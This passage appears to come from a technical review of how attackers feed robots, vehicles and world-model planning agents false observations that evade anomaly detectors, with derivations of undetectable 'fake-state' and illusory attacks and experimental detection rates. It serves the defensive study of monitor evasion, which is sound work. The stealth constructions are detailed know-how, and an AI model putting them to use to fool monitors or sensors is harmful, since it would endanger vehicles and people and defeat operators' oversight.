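Some attackers disguise an object instead of inventing one. For example, a pattern printed on the back of a car may cause a camera's detection software to label the car a pedestrian. The car still moves like a car, and *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller et al., 2023) uses this to detect the attack. Its system, PercepGuard, tracks the box around an object over several frames and uses a recurrent neural network to guess the object's class from the box's size and movement. It raises an alarm if this guess differs from the camera's label.

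PercepGuard's developers reported that it caught 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did worse in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), where another team tested it on 147 sequences in which they had made cars look like pedestrians to the software. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.78 out of 1. Its main weakness is that the label and the box come from the same camera, so an attacker who can alter one may be able to alter the other. An adaptive attack in *FlyTrap* (2025) reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%.

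*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several kinds of evidence so that an attacker would have to fake all of them. It estimates each object's position, size and speed in three dimensions, then considers the object's texture, its behaviour over time and its interactions with other objects. The software may misread a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, but other cars still slow down for it. A statistical model called a conditional random field weighs this evidence and picks the most likely label for each object. PhySense then compares that label with the camera's.

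PhySense detected and corrected over 99% of misclassified objects in tests on two driving datasets and a simulator. Yu and colleagues also tried it on the road in a Tesla Model 3, against printed patches, patterns on a screen and projected light. They then tested it against attackers who knew about the defence, and concluded that it makes attacks considerably harder but not impossible.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how to protect a port from uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary vessels. A camera classifies each boat, and radar measures its motion, which the attacker cannot easily falsify. Like a decoy car, the disguise is not strictly a falsified observation, but it also leaves the defender with a misleading label.

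The alarm fires if a boat exceeds its apparent class's limit on either speed or closing rate, which is how fast it approaches the protected site. Reifschneider set the limits from a week of recorded US ship traffic so that about 5% of harmless approaches would exceed each limit. For recreational boats, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. No recordings of real attacks are public, so Reifschneider replaced the final part of recorded harmless approaches with a simulated attack.

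The closing-rate limit caught 94–95% of boats that looked recreational and attacked in a straight line at 15 or 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles. The speed limit caught only 12% of them, because they were travelling below it. Together, the two limits flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches but 12.3% of those by recreational boats, which are the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker.

An attacker who knows the limits can stay below both by approaching at an angle. A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees away from the direct line, closes at about 10 knots. The limits flagged 27% of these approaches, but none when the measurements covered only the attack itself. But a boat that keeps its closing rate below the limit needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles away. If it turns directly towards the site for the last mile, the alarm usually fires, but gives only about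 half a minute of warning.

This is an advantage over PercepGuard because the attacker has to change how the boat moves as well as how it looks. But the label itself contributed little, since detection of the 15- and 20-knot attacks fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points when Reifschneider applied the same limits to every class. Most of the benefit came from measuring motion towards the site. Simple limits also beat statistical models of normal boat movement, the best of which caught about 80% of these attacks. These figures all come from simulated attacks that used ship-transponder data in place of radar.

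### Positions that do not fit the vehicle's own motion

Attackers can also falsify a vehicle's own position, for example with counterfeit satellite signals. The defender can check whether the reported motion fits the vehicle's control inputs and the readings from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Choi, Lee and colleagues called this a control invariant approach in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018), and SAVIOR (2020) also uses physical invariants. An invariant is a relationship that holds as long as the vehicle obeys physics, such as the lane robot's equation of motion.

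Inertial sensors make the check stronger because they do not depend on satellite signals. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s turns at 0.1 radians per second, while false satellite positions show it driving straight. The sideways gap between the two paths grows as ½ × 15 × 0.1 × t². It is 0.75 m after one second and almost 7 m after three, so the false path soon becomes easy to detect.

Slow drift is harder to catch because inertial sensors have errors that build up over time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. The lane robot from the earlier example drifted almost 2 m in ten seconds, so a sensor of this quality could expose it, but a drift ten times slower would stay hidden.

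*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes more sensitive methods. Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) forecast a vehicle's next position from its onboard sensors and compare it with the satellite reading, much as a planning agent would. Kujur and colleagues (2024) add up small disagreements between satellite and inertial data, and can detect deviations of centimetres in under a minute. Combining sensors does not guarantee safety, though. Shen and colleagues' FusionRipper attack (2020) spoofed the satellite position when the car's software was giving it the most weight, and the internal checks raised no alarm.

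Aldeen and colleagues check satellite positions against what the car is doing rather than exactly where it is. They trained two vision-language models, which process images and text together, to classify four-second clips as driving straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. The models receive camera frames and a sentence describing changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Separate software works out the same behaviour from the satellite positions, and the system raises an alarm if the two methods keep disagreeing.

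They trained the models on drives in Tokyo and tested them on drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. Instead of broadcasting false signals, they edited the recorded positions in three ways:

- For ten turns, they mirrored the path so that a left turn looked like a right turn or the reverse, and moved it onto nearby roads. Both models caught all ten.
- In 20 clips of a stationary car, they made the position drift forward. Both models caught all 20.
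- In 60 clips of a moving car, they froze the position. One model caught 56 and the other 53.

These are small tests of obvious contradictions, and they include only spoofed positions, so they do not give a false-alarm rate. The camera may not be essential, since the models classified 82–86% of clips correctly without it, compared with 95% with it. For frozen and drifting positions, the system first compares the car's speed from satellite data with its speed from the wheels, and uses the vision-language model only to confirm a mismatch. It missed some frozen positions because the model wrongly classified the car as stopped, so comparing speeds alone might have worked as well or better.

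Slow drift is designed to defeat this check. If false positions gradually shift a car's reported location into the next lane while the car drives straight, the satellite data and the camera both indicate straight driving. Aldeen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding lane detection from the camera and a detailed map. The camera would then give the vehicle a second measurement of its lane position.

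### When the tracker carries a false position forward

Checking motion over time can also create a weakness. A car's tracking software links detections across frames so that a brief error, such as a missed detection, does not make the car lose track of an object. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed how an attacker can exploit this protection in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*.

The attacked tracker runs a Kalman filter on each object's position and velocity. In every frame, it looks for a detected box that overlaps the filter's prediction and uses that box to correct both estimates. At 30 frames per second, a typical setup starts a new track only after 6 detections and drops an old one only after 60 frames without a match. An attacker who only hides a car from the detector must therefore keep it hidden for about two seconds without a break before the tracker drops it.

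In Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking attack, a pattern added to the back of the car ahead makes the detector miss the real car and report a box slightly to one side. The false box is close enough to the predicted position for the tracker to accept it, but far enough away to change the velocity estimate. Suppose the box is 0.5 m to the left of the prediction and the tracker adds a fifth of that error to its per-frame velocity estimate. The track then moves left by 10 cm per frame, or 3 m per second at 30 frames per second, even if the attacker only hides the real car for another frame or two.

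When the real car reappears in the detections, it may be too far from the track to match. If so, the tracker keeps moving the false track along its predicted path for up to two seconds. It also does not track the real car for 0.2 seconds, until it has enough detections to start a new track. An attacker can use this to make a parked car seem to pull out, which could cause an emergency stop, or to make the car ahead seem to leave the lane.

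The attack needed two or three falsified frames on average across 20 video clips. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, but hiding the car for the same number of frames worked in at most 25% of cases. A single frame was enough in 30–50% of cases under some tracker settings. Jia and colleagues altered recorded video. Zhang and colleagues cite a later study in which Müller and colleagues misled a different type of tracker by projecting patterns into the real scene.

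A check for smooth, plausible motion would probably not flag the hijacked track, because after the first few frames the track consists entirely of the tracker's own predictions. The tracker has no matching detections to compare with those predictions, so there is no residual to measure. A monitor could look for a track that continues without detections while a new track starts beside it. But the same pattern can occur in ordinary traffic, when a car passes behind a truck and comes out at a different speed.

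## Can a stream of false observations fit the model exactly?

The lane robot's three-sigma test fires when a position reading is more than 0.42 m from the prediction. An attacker who can compute each prediction can always send a reading 0.40 m to the right of it without triggering the test. The Kalman filter has a gain of 0.5, so each false reading moves the position estimate 0.2 m to the right. The robot steers 0.2 m to the left each time to compensate, and after ten readings, or one second, it is 2 m from where it should be. The sudden 2 m shift did similar damage but also set off about 0.3 seconds of alarms.

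Detectors that add up evidence leave the attacker less room, but they do not stop the drift:

| Detector | Largest steady residual it tolerates | Drift per step | Time to drift 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma test | 0.42 m | 0.21 m | 0.9 s |
| Chi-squared test over ten steps | 0.23 m | 0.12 m | 1.7 s |
| CUSUM on the residual's size, allowance of 1.5 standard deviations | 0.21 m | 0.11 m | 1.9 s |
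| CUSUM on q, allowance of 1.5 | 0.17 m | 0.09 m | 2.3 s |

The two versions of CUSUM differ because q is the square of the residual, so a residual of only 1.22 standard deviations gives a q of 1.5.

A steady residual also keeps the same sign, which a monitor like that of Bonczek and colleagues would detect. To pass every possible test, the false readings must produce residuals that match clean ones in every respect, including an average of zero. An attacker can do this with a falsification that the model carries forward by itself.

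### A falsification that obeys the robot's own dynamics

Suppose the true state x and the reading y follow

x' = A x + B u + w and y = C x + v

where u is the agent's action, and w and v are the disturbance and the sensor noise. For the lane robot, A, B and C are all 1. The attacker subtracts C s from every reading, and updates s by the rule s' = A s. Now consider the state x̃ = x − s, which Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, call the fake state:

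x̃' = (A x + B u + w) − A s = A x̃ + B u + w

false reading = C x + v − C s = C x̃ + v

These are the robot's own equations, with the same disturbances and sensor noise. The false readings are exactly what the sensor would have reported if the robot had been at x̃ instead of x when the attack began. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) likewise defines an attack as undetectable if normal operation from some other starting state would have produced the same output.

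The attack therefore leaves evidence only at the start, when the robot's estimate still fits the true state x but the readings begin to fit the fake state x − s. If the initial s is small, noise hides the mismatch, which then fades as the estimate moves to the fake state.

The harm depends on A. If the road is domed, so that at each step the robot slides outwards by 10% of its distance from the centre, then A is 1.1, and a falsification that starts at 1 mm grows to 0.001 × 1.1ᵗ metres after t steps. It passes 1 m at step 73, about seven seconds into the attack. By then the robot is 1 m from the centre of the lane, but its observations place it at the centre because its steering keeps the fake state there. Starting at 0.1 mm instead delays this by only 24 steps. On the flat road A is 1, so the falsification stays at 1 mm and does no harm. On a road that pulls the robot towards the centre,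 with A at 0.9, it shrinks below 0.1 mm within 22 steps.

A system with several linked quantities can be vulnerable even if none of them grows by itself. Khazraei and colleagues simulated a car that drives at 25 m/s and steers by camera, with 100 updates a second. Their attack starts with a false heading of 0.001 radians, a tenth of the heading sensor's typical noise. Under the car's equations, this false heading stays constant and implies 0.25 mm of sideways movement per step, so the attacker shifts the camera image to match. The false position and heading agree at every step, and after 40 seconds the position is off by 1 m. In 1,000 simulated runs, a chi-squared detector and a CUSUM detector raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

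An attacker can also ignore the true readings and send the output of a simulated robot that receives the real robot's steering commands. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call this type of attack a statistical duplicate. If the simulation starts at the true position and uses the right amounts of noise, its readings have exactly the same distribution as clean ones from the first step. The two robots drift apart because they receive the same steering commands but different disturbances. On the flat road the typical gap is 0.1 m times the square root of the number of steps, or 1 m after 10 seconds and 2 m after 40. On the domed road it reaches 1 m by step 17. The attacker cannot choose the direction of the gap and, unlike in the s' = A s attack, has to know the steering commands and the noise levels.

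### How undetectable is an attack?

A real attacker may settle for an imperfect imitation. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measure its quality with the KL divergence, which expresses how far two probability distributions differ:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

Here τ is a whole trajectory of observations and actions, P(τ) is its probability without an attack, and Q(τ) is its probability under attack. An ε-illusory attack lowers the agent's expected reward as far as possible while keeping this divergence at or below ε. Measuring whole trajectories matters because each observation can look ordinary even when the change from one to the next is impossible.

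In a perfect illusory attack, the attacker changes some observations but the divergence is zero, so every trajectory is exactly as likely with the attack as without it. Any detection rule therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases and does no better than guessing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to illustrate what an attacker gives up by matching the model exactly. The world is in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, only one of which is right for that state. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. This average and the figures that follow are consistent with rewards of 2 for the right action in state 1, 0.5 for the right action in state 2 and 0 for a wrong action.

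An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the average reward to 0, but also makes the agent observe state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. Over 30 episodes, the agent sees state 1 about 20 times instead of the expected 10, a difference of nearly four standard deviations.

To remain undetectable, the attacker has to preserve the frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3. The best way to do this is as follows:

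- When the true state is 1, always report state 2.
- When the true state is 2, report state 1 half of the time and the truth otherwise.

The agent then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it should. But it receives a true report, and acts correctly, only in the remaining third of episodes, so it earns 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. No perfect attack on this task can do more damage, because each false report of state 1 has to replace a true one, and state 1 occurs in only a third of episodes.

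The same reasoning applies to larger tasks. Suppose someone wants to make a delivery robot brake by showing it false pedestrians. A perfect attack can show pedestrians only as often as real ones would appear, so for each false one it adds, it must hide a real one elsewhere. An attacker who accepts a small positive ε has more freedom, but the divergences add across independent episodes, so 1,000 attacked trips give a detector 1,000 times the divergence of one trip.

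If an attacker sent the agent its own predictions, every residual would be zero, which never happens with genuine readings. Most detectors fire only on large residuals and would miss this, but a designer could easily add an alarm for residuals that are too small. A learned model also makes characteristic errors. For example, the real quadcopter's vertical speed always lagged behind its forecast, so false readings without that lag would stand out. To avoid detection, false readings need to fit the real dynamics, including the model's usual errors. Subtracting C s from genuine readings automatically preserves much of the real dynamics and these errors.

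### When no detector is good enough

Khazraei and colleagues define stealth without reference to any particular detector. In their terms, an attack is ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. The detector may use every reading since the system started and process them in any way. They prove that an attack meets this standard if

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log [1 / (1 − ε²)]

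where Q and P are the distributions of all the readings with and without the attack. This puts the two distributions in the opposite order to Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition, which can change the value but not whether it is zero.

The divergence can be very small, as in the domed road example. An attack that starts at 1 mm shifts the first residual by 1 mm on average, the next by about 0.5 mm, and so on, while the residual's standard deviation is about 15 cm. Summing (average shift)² / (2 × variance) over all steps gives a total divergence of about 0.00003, however long the attack lasts. By the inequality above, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A detector that fires on 5% of clean runs will therefore catch at most about 5.6% of attacks, even though every attack ends with the robot off the road.

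Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, extend the result to nonlinear systems. If the system moves by x' = f(x, u) + w, the attacker updates the falsification by

s' = f(x, u) − f(x − s, u)

so the fake state x − s again follows the system's own equations. Khazraei and Pajic prove that an attacker with full knowledge can cause an arbitrarily large deviation with an arbitrarily small ε if two conditions hold:

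- The open loop is unstable. Take two copies of the system that start almost in the same place and receive identical actions and disturbances. However small the initial gap, they can end up any distance apart.
- The closed loop is stable. If each copy instead has its own working controller, and the disturbances are still identical, the gap between them shrinks exponentially.

A broomstick balanced on a hand satisfies both conditions. Without correction it falls, and a skilled person can quickly recover from a small tilt. If the person sees only a video of a second broomstick, which tilts slightly differently and responds to the same hand movements, they will keep the broomstick in the video upright while the one on their hand falls.

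Instability helps the attacker because it enlarges the falsification without further tampering that the model could detect. Under the system's dynamics, s grows just as a real difference of that size would. Tight feedback also helps the attacker because the controller acts on the fake state. The faster it brings the fake state back to its normal path, the sooner the readings match those of an unattacked run, and the smaller the total mismatch.

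Khazraei and Pajic's upper bound on the divergence is proportional to the square of the initial mismatch, and it shrinks with faster feedback and more noise. Halving the starting value of s therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, though the damage takes somewhat longer to appear. The starting value can't be zero, because s would then stay at zero. The bound may overstate the importance of fast feedback. If random disturbances affect every part of the state, they can hide a small initial mismatch even when the controller recovers slowly.

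Noise is essential to the attack. Khazraei and Pajic point out that in a system with no disturbances and no sensor noise, a detector could in theory notice any change to a reading, however small. A more precise sensor therefore makes it harder to start the attack unnoticed. On the domed road, though, reducing the starting value tenfold delays the attacker by only 24 steps.

These theorems give sufficient conditions for an attack to exist, so a system that fails the conditions is not necessarily safe. Khazraei and colleagues say so, although they expect that an open-loop stable system can be secure. Khazraei and Pajic also assume that a tiny change in the readings causes only a small change in the controller's internal state. A planning agent that picks the best of several hundred random plans may respond to a tiny change with an entirely different plan. The proof doesn't cover such an agent,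 but an attacker might still succeed against it.

### How much harm fits below the alarm

If the dynamics do not amplify errors, an attacker has to keep falsifying observations to drive the system off course, and the detector limits how large the falsifications can be. The reachable set contains every state to which an attacker can bring the system while keeping alarms within some limit, such as no alarms at all.

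Hashemi and colleagues start from the error e in the filter's estimate, meaning the true state minus the estimated one. For a robot with one sensor and gain K, it follows

e' = A e − K r + w

In normal operation the residual r depends on the error e, so it corrects the error. An attacker who replaces the genuine residual can set r to anything up to the threshold, which removes the correction. On the flat road, a residual of −0.40 m adds 0.2 m to the error at every step, so the reachable set has no limit. On the road that removes a tenth of any offset per step, the same attack with the same gain stops increasing the error at 2 m, because the road then removes the same 0.2 m per step that the attacker adds. Ignoring disturbances, the reachable set for the error extends 2 m in each direction.

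With several sensors, the set is a region in many dimensions and is usually impractical to calculate exactly, so Hashemi and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid. In their simulated example, the attacks that reached furthest without raising an alarm held every residual exactly at the threshold.

An attack that triggers no alarms can be noticed if anyone is watching for their absence. The lane robot normally has a false alarm about every 37 seconds, so several minutes without one would be odd. A hidden attack avoids this by triggering alarms at the usual rate. A detector that only counts alarms does not limit how far a reading exceeds the threshold, so once every 37 seconds the attacker could send a reading 10 m from the prediction and move the estimate by 5 m. The reachable set of a hidden attack is therefore unlimited even in a stable system. In Hashemi and colleagues' simulations, the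 set grew noticeably only when the values of q at the alarm steps were at least ten times the threshold. A second, much higher threshold would rule out such readings and add few false alarms.

Designers can also shrink the set by changing the filter. In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) choose the filter's gain to minimise the ellipsoid around the errors that a hidden attack can cause, excluding the attack's rare extreme readings. A lower gain gives each reading less weight, whether it is true or false. Halving the lane robot's gain to 0.25 and resetting its three-sigma threshold would cut the fastest silent drift from 0.21 to 0.11 m per step, but it would also raise the normal error in the position estimate from 7.1 to 8.9 cm. The total drift is unlimited with either gain because A is still 1.

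Urbina and colleagues propose comparing detectors by how much damage an attack can do undetected, and the size of the reachable set is one way to measure that damage. It covers every attack that stays within the alarm limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. However, it depends on an accurate model of the dynamics and noise, which the designer of a learned world model may not have.

### What the attacker needs

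Starting without a noticeable prediction error is the easiest requirement for an attacker with time, who can begin with a small falsification and wait. A perfect attack is harder because even the first false observation must have the right distribution. Franzmeyer and colleagues meet this condition in simulation by using tasks whose starting states are distributed symmetrically about a point. The attacker reflects the true starting state through that point to get an equally likely false one, then generates each later observation from the previous false observation and the agent's actual action. Few real tasks have this symmetry, and an attacker who begins mid-task must also match the observations the agent has already received.

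The dynamics are harder to learn, but the attacker may not need to know much about them. For a linear system, Khazraei and Pajic show that A and C are enough, whereas earlier attacks also required the controller and the filter gain. Small errors may not matter either. If the true A on the domed road is 1.12 and the attacker assumes 1.1, the fake state receives an unexplained push of 2% of s at each step. When s is 1 m, the push is 2 cm, compared with ordinary disturbances of about 7 cm. A detector that combines errors over many steps could eventually find this bias, but s grows by 10% per step and the robot would soon be off the road.

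Rani and Franceschetti consider perfect knowledge unrealistic and study an attacker who has to learn the dynamics by watching. Their agent has no world model. It has learned how much reward to expect from each action in each state, and it checks whether the transitions it observes deliver that value on average. Errors in the attacker's model shift these averages. Given enough observations, the detector catches the attack without false alarms, with near certainty, if

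smallest shift > 2 (1 + γ) × largest error in the agent's values

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to future rewards. The factor of 2 is there because the agent's own errors can both imitate an attack and hide one. Longer watching improves the attacker's model and reduces the left side, while longer training reduces the right side. The agent's training time has to grow in proportion to the attacker's watching time to keep its advantage. This is encouraging for an agent that has trained for months, but the guarantee requires it to revisit the same states many times during the attack, and a robot can leave its lane in seconds.

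The attacker may also need to know the true state x and the agent's actions u. In a linear system neither matters, since s' = A s doesn't depend on them and the genuine readings already include the effects of the agent's actions. In a nonlinear system both can matter. Khazraei and colleagues show that the attack becomes easier to detect as the attacker's estimate of the state gets worse. An attacker can do without the estimate by using s' = f(s), but then a more damaging attack is easier to detect. Most planning agents have nonlinear dynamics, so hiding their actions and states from outsiders should make an attack harder.

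The assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker controls the necessary sensors, though the attacker does not need all of them. According to *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), an attacker can do unlimited undetected damage to a linear system only if some combination of its states grows by itself and affects only sensors that the attacker controls. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) gives a similar condition for an attack that continues over time. A single sensor outside the attacker's control is therefore enough to prevent unlimited undetected damage if it measures the growing quantity. On the domed road, the readings from a second position sensor that the attacker does not control would soon differ from those of the first, but a thermometer would not help because the robot's position does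 not affect it.

Cameras make the attack harder in practice, because the attacker has to produce an image of the scene as it would look from the fake state. Khazraei and colleagues prove that suitable images would work, but don't give a general way to create them. For lane keeping, they suggest shifting the real image sideways or choosing from recorded frames. They doubt that physical spoofing could deliver such images, and expect an attacker to need access to the camera's firmware, its driver software or its connection to the controller. The falsification must also be as large as the error the attacker wants to cause. To put a robot 1 m out of position without detection, the attacker needs a convincing view from 1 m away from its true position, in every frame and from every camera that could reveal the difference.

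## How well do attacks that respect the model's expectations work in experiments?

False observations that fit the model's expectations evade detectors in experiments as well as in theory. When attackers had to keep their false observations plausible over time, detection rates fell sharply, sometimes to the ordinary false alarm rate. These attacks usually had drawbacks, such as doing less damage, taking longer, or requiring inside knowledge.

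### The same robots, attacked with and without consistency

In the most direct comparison, Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked agents on four simulated tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), and running with the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots. Each agent used a trained policy rather than planning, while PEDM, the ensemble detector described earlier, predicted the agent's observations. A CUSUM rule added up PEDM's anomaly scores, with the threshold set so that 3% of clean episodes raised an alarm.

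The ordinary attacker was a network trained to minimise the agent's reward by changing its observations, with a limit on the size of each change. The illusory attacker had the same aim and limit, but its training also penalised any false observation that differed from what the task's dynamics would produce, given the previous false observation and the agent's action. A third attacker, the perfect illusory one, sent the agent the output of a simulated robot, so it needed no training and had no size limit.

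The detector raised an alarm in these shares of episodes:

| Task | Ordinary attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Hopper | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

The ordinary and illusory attackers could change observations by the same amount, so the difference in detection comes from the consistency of the changes, not their size. Making the changes smaller helped the ordinary attacker much less than consistency helped the illusory one. When the limit was cut to a quarter, the detector still caught 76–100% of ordinary attacks and at most 1.5% of illusory ones.

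The theory predicts that any other detector would also have done no better than chance against the perfect attacks. That guarantee doesn't cover the trained illusory attacks, which were tested against only this one detector. In HalfCheetah, the detector should have raised about 31 false alarms in 1,000 episodes under these attacks, but it raised none. Perhaps the attacker learned to show the agent states that are easier to predict than usual. An operator who counted alarms would probably notice that they were missing within about 100 episodes.

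Ten graduate students also tried to spot the attacks by eye. They first watched videos of the normal pole and pendulum tasks. They then watched 42 short clips and marked any in which the system did not seem to be the same. They marked 81% of the clips with an ordinary attack, 32% of those with an illusory attack and 34% of those with no attack.

This is a very small study. The percentages fit 54 judgements per task and type of clip, or nine people watching six clips each, so one participant's answers may be missing. On that reading, the students marked 35 of 108 clips with an illusory attack and 37 of 108 clean ones. Even if the judgements were independent, a sample this small could hide a real difference of about ten percentage points. The pole clips were also only ten frames long. People can evidently see crude tampering in these tasks, but an experienced operator with more time might also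 notice an illusory attack.

### False frames inside a planning agent

Unlike these agents, LeWorldModel plans with the same world model that computes its surprise. The false camera frames of Bhosikar and colleagues, described earlier, cut its planning success from 87% to 35%. The researchers also tested whether surprise would have revealed the attack, using 498 clips and an alarm threshold set so that 5% of clean clips exceeded it.

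A single false frame in an otherwise clean clip was obvious. With a pixel change of at most 4 on the scale of 255, surprise rose to 70 times its normal level, and the alarm caught every clip. To the model, the block seemed to teleport. When they falsified all the frames in the same way, surprise was much less useful:

| Largest pixel change | Single false frame: clips flagged | All frames false: surprise compared with normal | All frames false: AUROC | All frames false: clips flagged |
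|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.4 times | 0.84 | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 5.4 times | 0.89 | 57% |
| 8 | 100% | 5.6 times | 0.91 | 59% |

Catching about half of the attacked clips is far better than guessing, and more encouraging for the defender than the results on illusory attacks. But if only one clip in 1,000 were attacked, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

The attack was also not designed to keep surprise low, and it used only the encoder. An attacker could also use the predictor, since LeWorldModel's developers have published the whole model. The detection rates of 44–59% therefore probably overstate how well surprise would detect an adaptive attack.

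The false scenes had a physical flaw that may explain part of the remaining surprise. They showed the agent in its true position but the block in the wrong place, so when the agent pushed the real block, the displayed block would move too, even if nothing seemed to touch it. A poor match between the altered frames and the intended false scene is unlikely to be the main cause, though it could contribute. In tests on single images, raising the limit from 4 to 8 closed 97% of the squared distance between the latent state and its target, up from 86%. Surprise did not fall as the match improved. An attacker might remove much of the remaining surprise by simulating how the false block would respond to the agent.

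However, the test favored the attacker in one respect. Every frame in these clips was false, so they never showed the block jumping from its true position to the false one. An attacker who started in the middle of an episode would cause that jump, and the results for single frames suggest that it would be easy to detect using surprise. To avoid the jump, the attacker would have to control the camera from the first frame or move the block gradually.

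### One encoder on both sides of the comparison

Surprise is weak against a sustained attack because LeWorldModel uses the same encoder for the observation and for the prediction:

surprise = ‖Enc(o[t+1]) − Pred(Enc(o[t]), a[t])‖

If only o[t+1] is false, the model still predicts from true images, so its prediction doesn't match the false one. If o[t] is false too, much of the error cancels, as it does with a constant offset. On Push-T the predictor uses three latent states, so once four frames in a row are false, the prediction error no longer depends on any true image.

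A better predictor would not solve this. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, prove this when small changes to pictures of two different scenes can give both the same latent state. Suppose that pushing left moves the block in one scene but misses it in the other. The predictor receives the same input in both cases, so it must make the same prediction, which cannot be right for both. An alarm that uses only latent states cannot distinguish the two scenes either. Real attacks usually make the latent states similar rather than identical, which leaves a difference for the alarm to detect, but that difference may be no larger than ordinary prediction error.

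Rathbun and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the encoder. They trained encoders to resist altered images and report significant improvements in four families of world models, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM.

They also distinguish two kinds of attack that should affect a residual detector differently. A state hallucination attack, like the one on the block, makes the model start from the wrong state but leaves its dynamics intact. A dynamic shift attack leaves the state roughly correct but changes the model's predictions of what actions do, so that it might predict that "stop" will make a robot speed up. A dynamic shift should be easier to catch, because the robot would stop, the next frame would still show roughly where it was, and the prediction would be wrong again each time the robot acted.

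### An input that the model never predicts

An attacker can also avoid the comparison by altering the image that specifies the goal, which has no residual because LeWorldModel never predicts it. Bhosikar and colleagues altered only this image, once, before each episode began. Changes of at most 4 per pixel reduced planning success on Push-T from 87% to 32%. Changes of up to 8 reduced it to 21%, almost as low as the 18% that resulted from replacing the image with one of the wrong goal.

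The planner worked properly, with true camera frames and predictions as accurate as usual, but it pushed the block toward the wrong place. At the higher limit, the block ended closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the attack does not affect what the alarm measures. The same would be true of attacks on other inputs that an agent takes as given, such as a map loaded at the start of a journey.

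The damage depends on the task. Changes of up to 4 cut the success rate from 86% to 38% in a two-room navigation task and from 61% to 30% in a task with a jointed arm. When a robot arm had to move a cube, the success rate fell only from 70% to 54%, although the attack worked at least as well on the encoder. In 73% of those episodes, the cube started close enough to its goal that the planner could succeed by leaving it alone.

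### Looking and moving like a person

The attacks described so far altered digital data. *FlyTrap* tests whether a printed object can satisfy consistency checks. The target is a drone that follows a person by camera. Its tracking software draws a box around the person in the image, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box at a constant size. The person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the software draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away. It may come close enough to crash or be caught in a net.

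The attack's developers first optimised the pattern solely to shrink the box. They then added constraints to make the result look natural. The false box had to keep the proportions of a person and shrink gradually, and other vision software had to produce results consistent with the tracker's. They tested both versions on recorded video with four trackers and two published defences. One was PercepGuard, which classifies an object by the shape and movement of its box. The other was *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which compares the tracker's box with that of a separate object detector and checks whether the body parts inside it move like a person's.

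| What the person is doing | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Walking normally | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Holding an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Holding the original attack umbrella | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Holding the adapted attack umbrella | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack succeeded almost completely against PercepGuard. The result for VOGUES is harder to interpret. Its alarm rate of 52% was still 14 times the rate for a person walking normally, so in that sense the defence continued to work. But an ordinary umbrella, which hides most of the body, caused even more alarms. If users raised the threshold enough to stop ordinary umbrellas from triggering alarms, the adapted attack would probably go undetected too. A drone that never needs to follow people with umbrellas could keep the strict threshold.

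Muller and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on VOGUES need perturbations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on object tracking. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants the changes to go unnoticed, but it matters less for an umbrella, because its owner can print anything on it. The comparison is not exact, because VOGUES was built to track several objects. The umbrella's developers had to adapt it to a single target, and they retrained its movement model because the original was not public.

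A third defence, VisionGuard, is closest to a world-model residual. It forecasts the drone's motion from its recent motion and raises an alarm if the actual motion differs too much from the forecast. The umbrella attack went undetected at every threshold tested, including some at which normal flight caused an alarm. Because the box shrank smoothly, the drone accelerated smoothly, as it would if the person were walking away. The test used only one attacked flight and one normal flight, both in a simulator.

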